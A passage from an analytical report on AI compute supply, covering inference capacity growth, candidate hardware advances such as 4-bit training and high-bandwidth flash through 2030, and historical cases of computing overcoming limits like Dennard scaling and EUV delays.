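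That lag is roughly consistent with the estimates of catch-up progress. China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute can match it after about nine months. If it falls 60-fold a year, the developer can do so after about six months. This comparison is crude, because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute a single company has, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

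Chinese developers have followed the frontier closely, but they haven't shown that they can advance it with much less compute. In September 2026, American models had the three highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Distillation, or training on another model's output, makes it even harder to tell how far better algorithms have replaced compute. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, and outsiders can't tell how much any such training helped. If the leading developers stalled, their followers could catch up, but would then have no stronger models to learn from.

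### Cheaper serving of AI agents

Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier, and measures raw compute as peak speed with 8-bit numbers. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold growth.

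Epoch AI estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent has already read 262,000 tokens and processes about 1,000 new ones. That number depends heavily on the size and speed of the chip's memory and on its connections to other chips. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* reports that the records of long conversations can fill the high-bandwidth memory, so operators move some of them to slower storage.

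Nvidia's newer chips are much better at running agents. In Epoch's model, one GB300 serves as many agents as eight H200s (an improved H100), though its advantage in raw arithmetic is far smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents.

The 4.6-fold gain therefore comes mostly from hardware, and the index leaves software out. When Epoch AI checked the index against an open model, Kimi K3, the GB300's real output was about half what the index predicted. Growth should also slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip is about 2.2-fold instead of eightfold.

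Better algorithms can add to these gains, especially for long texts. Epoch AI measured how long models take to begin answering. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the wait grew with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long meant a wait about 100 times as long. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the wait was only a little over ten times as long. These results suggest that some developers could still use much less compute, although the measurements don't show how much each company used.

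Much less of this carries over to training. Pretraining processes huge batches of text at once and depends mainly on raw arithmetic, so the 2.6-fold figure is the better estimate for it. Reinforcement learning benefits more, because the model has to generate many attempts. Suppose a training run would spend half its time on generation, and the new chips do that part 1.8 times as fast as their raw arithmetic suggests. The whole run would then be about 1.3 times as fast, raising 2.6-fold growth to 3.3-fold. The gain would be smaller if the attempts were much shorter than the 262,000 tokens in Epoch's test.

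More efficient serving could also free chips for research. If a developer splits its compute evenly between serving customers and research, halving the compute each request needs would let it move a quarter of its chips to research, increasing research compute by 50%. Compute growing fourfold a year takes about three and a half months to increase that much. But demand for tokens is growing around tenfold a year, so customers would probably use most of the freed compute.

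## Which hardware changes could lift the limits, and how soon

Training with 4-bit numbers is the only new hardware method that looks ready to add much computing power before 2030. It could make training about 1.6 to 2 times as fast, but this is a one-time gain. Flash memory placed beside the processor could ease the HBM shortage for some kinds of inference from 2028 or 2029. Most of the other candidates are too far from mass production, save too little, or need factories that are already short of capacity.

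### A test for hardware claims

Companies often announce devices that are ten or a hundred times better than today's in some respect. Four questions help to judge such a claim:

- Which scarce input does the device save?
- How much of the whole system does it improve?
- Has anyone only simulated it, or have they built it, sent samples to customers or sold it in volume?
- Does making it require factories and machines that are already scarce?

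The share of the system matters because everything the device leaves alone costs as much as before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument about speed in 1967, and the formula that bears his name works for cost too:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total cost that the device affects, and s is how many times cheaper it makes that share. Suppose memory is two thirds of a chip's cost and logic (the processor itself) is one third. Making logic ten times cheaper would make the whole chip 1 / (0.667 + 0.033), or about 1.4, times cheaper, and even free logic would make it only 1.5 times cheaper.

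Real chips are more lopsided. With the cost shares that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, the gains are:

| Component | Share of cost | Gain if ten times cheaper | Gain if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 63% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Packaging | 15% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Logic | 13% | 1.13 | 1.15 |

These shares cover only the chip's components and leave out networking, cooling, power equipment and buildings, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of total cost. Memory is then at most 38% of the total (60% × 63%), so making it ten times cheaper would give a gain of at most 1.5 times.

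During a shortage, the formula should use shares of the scarce input instead of shares of cost. Dylan Patel estimates that one gigawatt of chips requires 2 million EUV exposures. About 55% of these are for 3 nm processor wafers and about 43% are for memory wafers, so logic accounts for more than half of the exposures even though it is a small part of a chip's cost. Halving the exposures on 3 nm wafers would let the same machines produce 1.38 times as many chips, and halving those on memory wafers would let them produce 1.27 times as many.

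A breakthrough also has to beat ordinary progress. Patel describes Nvidia as tripling or quadrupling performance every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%, so performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 each year. Forecasts of compute already include this growth.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Developers have already sped up training by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by Nvidia, rates 4-bit arithmetic as twice as fast as 8-bit on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300. Four-bit numbers also take about half as much memory as 8-bit ones.

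A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format can take only 15 values: zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scale so that the format can cover a useful range. If the largest number in a group is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, and the chip stores 0.12 as 6. It has to store 0.045, which is 2.25 on this scale, as either 2 or 3.

Always rounding to the nearest value would push some numbers the same way at every step, and the errors could build up over a long run. Nvidia's method therefore rounds some numbers at random. It rounds 2.25 down to 2 three quarters of the time and up to 3 one quarter of the time, so the average stays 2.25. The method also mixes numbers together before rounding, so that one very large value doesn't make the rest of its group less precise, and it keeps the most sensitive layers in 16 bits.

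#### How well it works

Nvidia first trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision on 10 trillion tokens. At the end of training, its prediction error was slightly more than 1.5% higher than that of an 8-bit version. The two scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (62.58% for the 4-bit model and 62.62% for the 8-bit one), though the 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding.

The largest public test is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also by Nvidia. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token, so training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6e24 FLOP, a sixth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. At three points in the run, Nvidia continued training a copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's error was less than 0.4% higher than the copy's. This is encouraging, but each copy started from the 4-bit model, so this was not a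 comparison with a model trained in 16 bits from the beginning.

The gaps were larger in other experiments. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 1 trillion tokens with an improved method. The models' final errors were about 0.8% and 1.2% higher than those of the 16-bit versions. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports gaps of 0.87% to 4%, depending on the method, for an 8-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens.

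Even small gaps like these can cancel much of the gain in speed. If half of a model's error lies above the floor and the exponent in the scaling law is 0.05, closing a 0.4% gap takes 17% more compute, and closing a 1.2% gap takes 61% more. If the exponent is 0.15, closing them takes 5% and 17% more.

#### How much faster training would be

Neither of Nvidia's accuracy results shows how much faster a whole training run becomes. Some of the work has to stay in higher precision. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) examines a mixture-of-experts model in which about 75% of the parameters used at each step run in 4 bits. If the work that takes up 75% of an 8-bit run's time became twice as fast, the whole run would be 1.6 times as fast. If that work became three times as fast, the whole run would be twice as fast. These speedups would equal six to nine months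 of growth in compute at a rate of 2.5-fold a year.

Developers probably can't repeat the trick by going to 2 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat lower precision as if it removed some of a model's parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and γ is a constant that "Scaling Laws for Precision" estimates from 465 training runs. The cost of training falls in proportion to P, but below some point the model loses effective parameters faster than the arithmetic gets cheaper. The paper puts the best precision at 7 to 8 bits and finds that below 4 bits a model has to be more than four times as large to perform as well. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at best halve the cost of each operation, so a model four times as large would still cost at least twice as much to train on the same data.

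Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and better rounding methods have since made 4 bits more attractive than their formula implies. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) argued in *Quartet* that doing all the main computations in 4 bits could be the best choice. But when Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. It remained stable when they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. They also found that short tests often rank the methods wrongly, so the lack of a full-size comparison is a serious gap in the evidence.

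### Flash memory beside the processor

The price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The capacity of a single chip of DRAM, the memory technology behind HBM, used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling now takes more than ten. Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, still doubles in capacity every three years.

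High-bandwidth flash stacks flash chips in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, give rough figures for one stack of each:

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read speed | 1.6 TB a second | 1.6 TB a second |
| Delay before data arrives | Thousands of nanoseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Number of writes before it wears out | Low | High |

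Flash can't store a model's parameters during training because it would wear out. A run on 15 trillion tokens, with an update every 16 million tokens, changes every parameter about 940,000 times, but even durable flash cells typically last only about 100,000 writes. During inference the parameters don't change, so flash can store them while HBM holds the record of the current conversation.

#### Simulated savings

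Sandisk, which invented high-bandwidth flash, claims from its own simulations that four processors with flash can match eight with HBM. In *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, An, Li and Du (2026) independently simulated nine models and five kinds of use to compare how many processors are needed to serve the same users at the same speed with and without flash.

Flash reduced the number of processors needed in 98 of 468 comparisons. In one favourable case, two processors with a total of eight flash stacks replaced 16 ordinary processors. That saves money as long as a stack costs less than 1.75 times as much as a processor ((16 − 2) / 8 = 1.75). If each stack costs half as much as a processor, 63 of the 98 cases still save money.

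The results depend heavily on what users do. Flash saved processors in over a third of the comparisons for short chats and for conversations that users pause and resume, but in none of the 108 comparisons for sessions modelled on coding agents. This is a serious weakness because agents account for much of the growth in demand. When An and colleagues varied their assumptions in 14 cases where flash had saved processors, the savings held under every setting in only two.

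Power is another uncertainty. An and colleagues allow each stack 20 watts, 18 of them for reading. At 8 trillionths of a joule per bit, 18 watts limits reading to 281 gigabytes a second, about a sixth of the speed in the table. Reading at full speed would take about 105 watts by the same calculation. Ma and Patterson assume less than 80 watts, while *HBF Sucks?* (2026) cites a design that needs 160. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) concludes that replacing HBM would require HBM-like reading speed and much better writing and durability.

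#### When it could arrive

Sandisk's schedule for high-bandwidth flash (HBF) has already slipped. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Sandisk promised the first samples for the second half of 2026. In August 2026 it had finished its first chip design and expected samples in 2027 and mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026). Nvidia had not announced plans to use HBF. Processor designers also need time to build it into their products, so large volumes before 2029 seem unlikely.

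High-bandwidth flash (HBF) could ease the shortage of factories, because manufacturers make flash in different plants from DRAM and without EUV machines. If it let designers halve the HBM on each chip without slowing the chip down, the same lithography machines could supply about 1.27 times as many chips. But HBF needs factories of its own, and ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* reports that Sandisk has no wafer plant apart from its joint venture with Kioxia, and that Kioxia has not joined the group developing the standard. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that each bit of HBF takes about 6.5 times as much wafer capacity as ordinary flash, according to HeadTopics' *Bernstein*.

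Kioxia has worked with Nvidia to connect ordinary solid-state drives directly to AI processors. TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM* describes a rack whose drives hold 82 times as much data as its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but deliver it at 1/320 of the speed. The drives can store large databases or old conversations, but they are far too slow to replace HBM.

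### Moving processors closer to memory

Moving data between memory and processor takes time and energy, and a shorter path saves both. Designers can put small processors inside the memory chips, or a separate processor chip under or next to the memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that computing inside memory gives 5 to 10 times the usual data speed per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for a separate chip nearby.

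For data centres, they still prefer to put the processor on a separate chip near the memory. A processor inside memory can quickly reach only the 32 to 64 megabytes next to it, so software would have to split Llama 3.1 405B, at 8 bits per parameter, into about 6,000 to 13,000 pieces. With processors near memory, 13 to 25 pieces would be enough. Logic inside a memory chip also takes up space that would otherwise store data, so computing inside memory could make the memory shortage worse.

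One form of three-dimensional stacking puts the processor in the bottom layer of an HBM stack. This doesn't move data any faster, but Ma and Patterson expect the memory to use a third to half as much power. Eight HBM4 stacks at 40 watts each draw 320 watts, so if the whole chip draws 1,800 watts, the saving makes it only 10% to 13% more efficient. More ambitious designs with denser connections could also move data faster, but stacked chips are harder to cool because they have less surface area. Running the processor slowly would help, though this suits inference better than training.

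Samsung, SK Hynix and AMD have built or designed versions of these devices, but Ma and Patterson present them as research directions rather than finished systems and give no measurements from a large language model in a data centre. They all still need DRAM, so they don't remove the dependence on memory factories.

Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by filling their chips with SRAM, a fast memory on the processor. Language models soon became too large for this memory, so both companies had to add external DRAM.

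### Light instead of electricity

Electrical signals weaken quickly in copper wires at high data rates, so links longer than a few metres already use light in glass fibres. Newer designs put the parts that convert electricity to light next to the processor or network switch. Nvidia announced such switches in 2025 and claimed 3.5 times better power efficiency. If networking takes 10% of a data centre's power, that gain would make the whole centre only about 8% more efficient. Better links could also let more chips work together on one model, but they wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

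Optical computing does arithmetic with light. A device can multiply by dimming a beam by a set amount and add by combining beams on one detector. The chip then has to convert the results back to electrical signals, which uses up much of the energy saved by computing with light.

In 2025 the start-up Lightmatter demonstrated an optical processor that could run ordinary neural networks, which earlier optical chips were too imprecise to do. By the company's figures, it did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. The demonstration did not show an advantage over electronic chips such as Nvidia's H100, which is rated at about 1.4 trillion per watt.

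### Analog and reversible circuits

Analog chips store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up. The memory array therefore does the multiplications and additions of a neural network without moving the parameters.

In 2023, IBM published one of the best results measured on an analog chip, 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt. That is around nine times the H100's 16-bit rating, though at lower precision. Five of these chips ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters, but Llama 3.1 405B is 9,000 times larger. Analog circuits are noisy and their cells are slow to rewrite, so they suit inference much better than training.

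Reversible circuits are designed to recover energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3e-21 joules, while an H100 uses about 7e-13 joules per operation. Each operation handles many bits, but there is still a lot of room for improvement. Vaire Computing, a British start-up, has tested circuits that recover some of their energy.

These circuits save the most energy when they switch slowly, so matching the output of an ordinary chip takes more silicon. That could be worthwhile if electricity were the main limit, but chips and lithography are likely to run short first, and the extra demand for silicon would make that shortage worse.

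### New lithography machines

The smallest detail a lithography machine can print is roughly:

detail = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The smallest detail a lithography machine can print depends partly on the process and partly on the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the mirrors collect. ASML's High-NA machines raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest detail from about 13 nanometres to 8. Chipmakers can then use a single exposure for some layers that now need two or more.

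Suppose High-NA machines cut the exposures on each 3 nm wafer from 20 to 15. Those wafers take about 55% of all EUV exposures, so the formula gives a gain of 1.16. This overstates the gain because the machines print only half the usual area at a time, so large AI processors need two exposures joined together. Building High-NA machines also takes skilled workers and suppliers that ASML needs for ordinary EUV machines. Intel and SK Hynix already have High-NA machines, but TSMC said in 2025 that it didn't need them for the process it planned to introduce in 2028.

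Other companies are working on the light source. The American start-up xLight wants to replace the tin droplets with a particle accelerator, in which magnets make fast electrons give off EUV light. A brighter source shortens each exposure but not the time the machine spends moving and aligning wafers. If exposure takes half of the total time, doubling the brightness lets the machine process about a third more wafers. The machine would still need ASML's other parts. Substrate, another American start-up, is trying to avoid ASML entirely by printing with X-rays. It would have to prove a whole manufacturing process as well as a machine, so it is very unlikely to contribute much before 2030.

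### What could arrive before 2030

The dates below follow the makers' plans where those exist and are otherwise rough judgements:

| Candidate | Input saved | Evidence | Earliest plausible volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit training | Processors, power | Nvidia trained a 550-billion-parameter model | 2026 |
| High-bandwidth flash | HBM, in inference | Simulations and a finished chip design | 2028 to 2029 |
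| Processors stacked with memory | Power | Prototypes; no published results for large models | About 2029 |
| Computing inside memory | Power | Prototypes; hard to program for large models | After 2030 |
| Optical links | Network power | Nvidia announced switches in 2025 | 2026 to 2027 |
| Optical computing | Possibly power | Working chip, less efficient than an H100 | After 2030 |
| Analog computing | Power, in inference | Chips ran a small speech model | After 2030 |
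| Reversible computing | Power | Test circuits | After 2030 |
| High-NA EUV | Exposures on the finest layers | Machines installed at chipmakers | 2027 to 2029 |
| New light sources | Exposure time | No proven use in chip production | After 2030 |

If lithography limits slowed the growth in new computing power from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, offsetting two years of slower growth would take a 2.8-fold gain. Going from 8 to 4 bits could provide a gain of roughly 1.7- to 2-fold for training, before subtracting the effect of higher error. Some of that gain may already be used up by then, because frontier developers may have already switched to 4 bits. They don't disclose what precision they use.

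Flash would help mainly with inference, but if serving chat users took fewer processors, more would be left for research. None of these devices seems likely to restore the old growth rate by itself before 2030. The best chance of closing the gap by then is to combine 4-bit training with ordinary improvements, such as faster EUV machines and better chip designs.

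## How computing passed its earlier limits

Since the 1950s, engineers have got past several limits that seemed likely to stop progress in computing. In most of the cases below, the solution already existed in some form when the old approach failed, but it often took ten years or more to come into wide use. The solutions also didn't always restore what the old approach had provided. For example, processor clock speeds have risen only slowly since 2005.

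| Limit | When engineers recognised it | What replaced the old approach | Age of the replacement | What engineers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring by hand | Mid-1950s | Integrated circuits | New in 1958–59 | Better individual components |
| Power used by small transistors | 1974 in theory, about 2004 in products | Multicore chips and graphics processors | Parallel computers dated from the 1960s | Automatic gains for existing programs |
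| Resolution of older light sources | 1980s and 1990s | Multiple patterning, then EUV | First EUV images in the mid-1980s | Simple, cheap printing |
| Training of neural networks | 1969 | Large networks trained on graphics processors | Main training method known since the 1970s | Hand-designed methods that were easier to understand |

### Wiring thousands of parts by hand

Early electronic equipment consisted of separate components that workers connected by hand, and the number of components grew quickly. According to Kilby's Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities* (2000), an American destroyer had 60 vacuum tubes in 1937, and one built after the war had more than 3,200 by 1952. Transistors were smaller and used less power than tubes, but workers still had to connect each one.

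Jack Morton of Bell Labs called the problem the "tyranny of numbers". If a single failed connection stops a machine, and each of its n connections has a chance p of failing in a given week, the machine gets through the week with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100,000, a machine with 10,000 connections has a 90% chance of lasting the week, one with 100,000 has a 37% chance, and one with a million has almost no chance.

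By the mid-1950s the American government was funding several possible solutions. Some projects gave all components the same size and shape so that machines could assemble them. Others made components from thin films or looked for new materials that could function as a whole circuit.

Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, proposed in July 1958 to make every component of a circuit from one piece of semiconductor. Resistors and capacitors made this way were worse than ordinary ones, but a single manufacturing process could produce the whole circuit. His first circuit worked on 12 September, but it used fine gold wires to connect the parts, a method the Computer History Museum's *1958* describes as impractical for production. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor solved this in 1959 by laying aluminium lines over a protective coating on the silicon. According to the Computer History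 Museum's *1959*, his colleagues had working versions in May 1960.

The integrated circuit was clearly a breakthrough, but it depended on methods manufacturers already had. Noyce recalled in *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce* (1975) that manufacturers were making hundreds of transistors at a time on one slice of silicon and then cutting them apart. Kilby told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that his invention "didn't have much new physics in it".

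Critics had good reasons to expect the integrated circuit to fail. Fewer than 10% of manufactured transistors worked, so if failures were independent, fewer than one in 10,000 circuits with four transistors would work. Jack Kilby, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, later conceded that the main objections were "basically true". Manufacturers overcame them by improving production, with help from military and space programmes that paid high prices.

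Adoption of the integrated circuit was slow. Phipps (2008), in *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit*, reports that Texas Instruments sold two to six units a month of its first circuit in 1960. The company won a large order for the Minuteman missile in 1962, but production was unreliable for much of 1963, and the business went through five managers in five years. The world market reached $158 million in 1966, eight years after Kilby's first circuit. In the meantime, computers kept improving with separate transistors. Control Data's 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, used about 400,000 of them.

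### Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly. In 1965 he gave the doubling period as one year, and in 1975 he changed it to two, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024). Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974, explains why chips with twice as many transistors didn't use twice as much power.

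A chip's power is roughly:

power = transistors × switches per second × energy per switch

The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance (how much charge the circuit has to move for each volt) times the square of the voltage. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains what happens when engineers make every dimension, and the voltage, 1.4 times smaller:

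- Twice as many transistors fit in the same area.
- Each one can switch 1.4 times as fast.
- Capacitance falls 1.4-fold and the square of the voltage falls 2-fold, so each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy.

When transistors shrink and their voltage falls in proportion, each generation of chips fits twice as many transistors in the same area, switches them 1.4 times as fast, and uses 2.7 times less energy per switch. Power stays the same, since 2 × 1.4 / 2.7 is about 1. If the voltage can't fall, the energy per switch drops only 1.4-fold and power doubles with each generation. A chip that starts at 130 watts, about the most that air can cool, would reach roughly 2,000 watts after four generations.

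Voltage stopped falling because transistors don't switch off completely. Each one has a threshold voltage, below which it should carry no current, but a little leaks through. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases that leakage up to tenfold. A transistor needs a lower threshold to stay fast at a lower supply voltage, so by the early 2000s further voltage cuts would have wasted more power than they saved. The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become so thin that current leaked through it. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the limit on the layer's thickness at about seven atoms.

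Designers had made the problem worse by roughly doubling clock speeds each generation, faster than transistors were improving. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues find in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that this was a main reason power per unit of chip area rose 30-fold from the mid-1980s.

#### A limit that engineers saw coming

Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned leakage. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* cites a 1995 paper, which Dennard co-wrote, that predicted leakage would remain manageable until 2004. The prediction was very accurate, yet in 2002 Intel was still talking publicly about processors running at 10 gigahertz (10 billion cycles a second).

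Intel's Pentium 4 doubled in speed within two years, reaching 3.06 gigahertz in November 2002. By early 2005 it had reached only 3.8 gigahertz, and AnandTech, a hardware review site, reported that current leakage wasted 35% to 50% of the chip's power. An Intel processor announced in June 2014 ran at 4.0 gigahertz, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years from 2002, it would have been about 170 gigahertz by then.

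In 2007 Intel began using a hafnium-based insulator in its transistors, which it had expected to cut leakage through the insulating layer more than a hundredfold. The new material helped transistors keep shrinking but didn't solve the problem with threshold voltage, so clock speeds didn't resume their earlier growth.

#### More processors instead of faster ones

Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Suppose a designer slows a core by 20%, which allows the voltage to fall by 20% too. The core's power use falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or about half. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

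Multiple cores speed up a program only if someone divides its work between them. By Amdahl's law, a program that spends a tenth of its time on steps that must run in order can never become more than ten times as fast, however many cores it uses. Until about 2004, existing programs ran faster on each new chip without changes, but afterwards programmers had to rewrite them to get most of the benefit.

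Hennessy and Patterson, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, show how performance on a standard set of ordinary programs slowed. The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale:

| Period | Growth a year | Share of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 100% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 49% |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 27% |
| 2015–2018 | 3% | 7% |

If a plateau means improving at most a quarter as fast as before, these programs reached one only about ten years after Dennard scaling ended. A limit can take a long time to have its full effect because engineers first use up the remaining ways around it. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) had warned that adding cores might soon stop helping much as well.

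Work that divides easily into parallel parts sped up far more. Graphics processors have hundreds or thousands of simple cores, because games need the same calculation for millions of pixels. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 had 128 cores at 1.35 gigahertz and could do about 350 billion 32-bit operations a second. The H100 of 2022 has almost 17,000 cores and can do about 67 trillion, roughly 190 times as many, with a clock less than 1.5 times as fast. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel, so the end of Dennard scaling harmed AI much less than ordinary software.

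The industry had solved an earlier power problem in a similar way. In the 1980s chipmakers moved to CMOS circuits, which use power mainly when they switch. Horowitz and colleagues note that CMOS had existed since 1963, but chipmakers adopted it widely only when the older circuits became too hot. CMOS was slower at first but used about a tenth of the power.

### Printing finer patterns while EUV was late

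The resolution formula given earlier shows why chipmakers wanted EUV. With 193-nanometre light and the best lenses, a single exposure can print details as small as about 40 nanometres, compared with about 13 for EUV.

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel set up an industry group to pay for research at American national laboratories. Early plans were to have EUV in factories by the mid-2000s, but Samsung and TSMC didn't begin using it for production until 2018 and 2019, more than 30 years after the first images.

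Dim light sources caused much of the delay. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of EUV light, so 2% of it is left after 11 reflections. Production machines needed a source of about 250 watts, but machines from around 2011 had sources of about 10 watts. Development became so expensive that Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for its research.

One way chipmakers kept shrinking transistors with older light was to put water between the lens and the wafer. They had planned to move from 193-nanometre light to 157-nanometre light, but water shortens the 193-nanometre wavelength to about 134 nanometres, which is shorter than the planned replacement. Microscope makers had used oil in the same way since the nineteenth century.

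The other way was multiple patterning, in which a chipmaker prints every second line of a dense pattern, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two exposures can halve the distance between lines, and more can reduce it further, but each extra exposure adds masks, processing steps and chances for misalignment.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Intel tried to fit more transistors onto its 10 nm chips using the same older deep ultraviolet light, and those chips reached large volumes about three years late. Intel stalled while the industry kept advancing, partly because TSMC had chosen an easier target.

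### Why neural networks took until 2012

Neural networks went through long periods of slow progress. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that could learn to sort inputs into two classes. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results, and output "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this kind couldn't learn some simple tasks.

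The best-known example is deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron must output "yes" when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than the threshold t. It must output "no" when both inputs are off, so t must be at least zero. But two weights that are each greater than t add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

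Networks with more layers can solve this problem, but researchers needed a good way to train them. The solution was backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, Paul Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986.

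Interest in neural networks recovered for a while. By the late 1990s, banks were using networks developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues to read cheques. But many researchers had moved to other statistical methods, which were easier to train and worked at least as well on the small datasets of the time.

AlexNet changed their minds in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained this network to recognise objects in photographs, and in the ImageNet competition its top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time. The runner-up missed 26.2%. AlexNet combined:

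- **Old methods.** It used backpropagation and a network design that LeCun had developed in the 1980s.
- **A large dataset.** Fei-Fei Li's team had paid people online to label millions of pictures, and AlexNet trained on 1.2 million of them.
- **Graphics processors.** Two chips made for gamers trained it in five to six days.
- **Some newer techniques.** One of these, dropout, switched off random parts of the network during training so that it memorised less.

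Training AlexNet took about 5e17 FLOP. The processor LeCun's team used in 1998 could do at most 400 million operations a second, so it would have needed about 40 years to do the same training. Without a large set of labelled pictures, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers would mostly have memorised its examples. AlexNet also benefited from graphics processors, which Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already used to win image-recognition contests in 2011.

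The most important idea was available by 1986, but researchers needed another 26 years of growth in computing power and data to show how well it worked. People sometimes cite this history as evidence that a new idea can rescue a stalled field, but it better supports the view that more computing power and data can.

### Failed predictions and the cost of keeping up

Many experts have predicted too early that transistors would stop shrinking. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a chip could hold at most 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. The H100 has about 10 billion per square centimetre. In 1999 Paul Packan, a researcher at Intel, warned in *Science* that the industry had no known solutions to several problems it would soon face, including insulating layers that were becoming too thin. The hafnium-based insulator solved the problem of thin layers eight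 years later.

Predictions like these are about when a particular design will stop working, and chipmakers responded by changing the design. Kilby said in his lecture that without new insulators, existing trends would leave just one electron to switch each transistor by 2020. Forecasts of continued progress have also failed, including Intel's prediction of a 10-gigahertz processor.

Moore's law also took more and more research to sustain. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and compared it with transistor growth of about 35% a year. At 2014 productivity, the number of researchers in 1971 would have produced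 growth of only about 2% a year.

The estimate probably overstates the decline somewhat, because part of that spending went to goals other than fitting more transistors on a chip. But a steady trend doesn't mean progress will continue without effort. Moore's law lasted because companies increased their spending for decades, which they could do because the market for chips kept growing.

### How far AI's position is similar

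These cases can't show how often computing gets past a limit, because it eventually did in all of them. Other replacements failed, such as the superconducting computers IBM spent years on before ending the project in 1983. The cases are more useful for working out what AI would need to get past its own limits.

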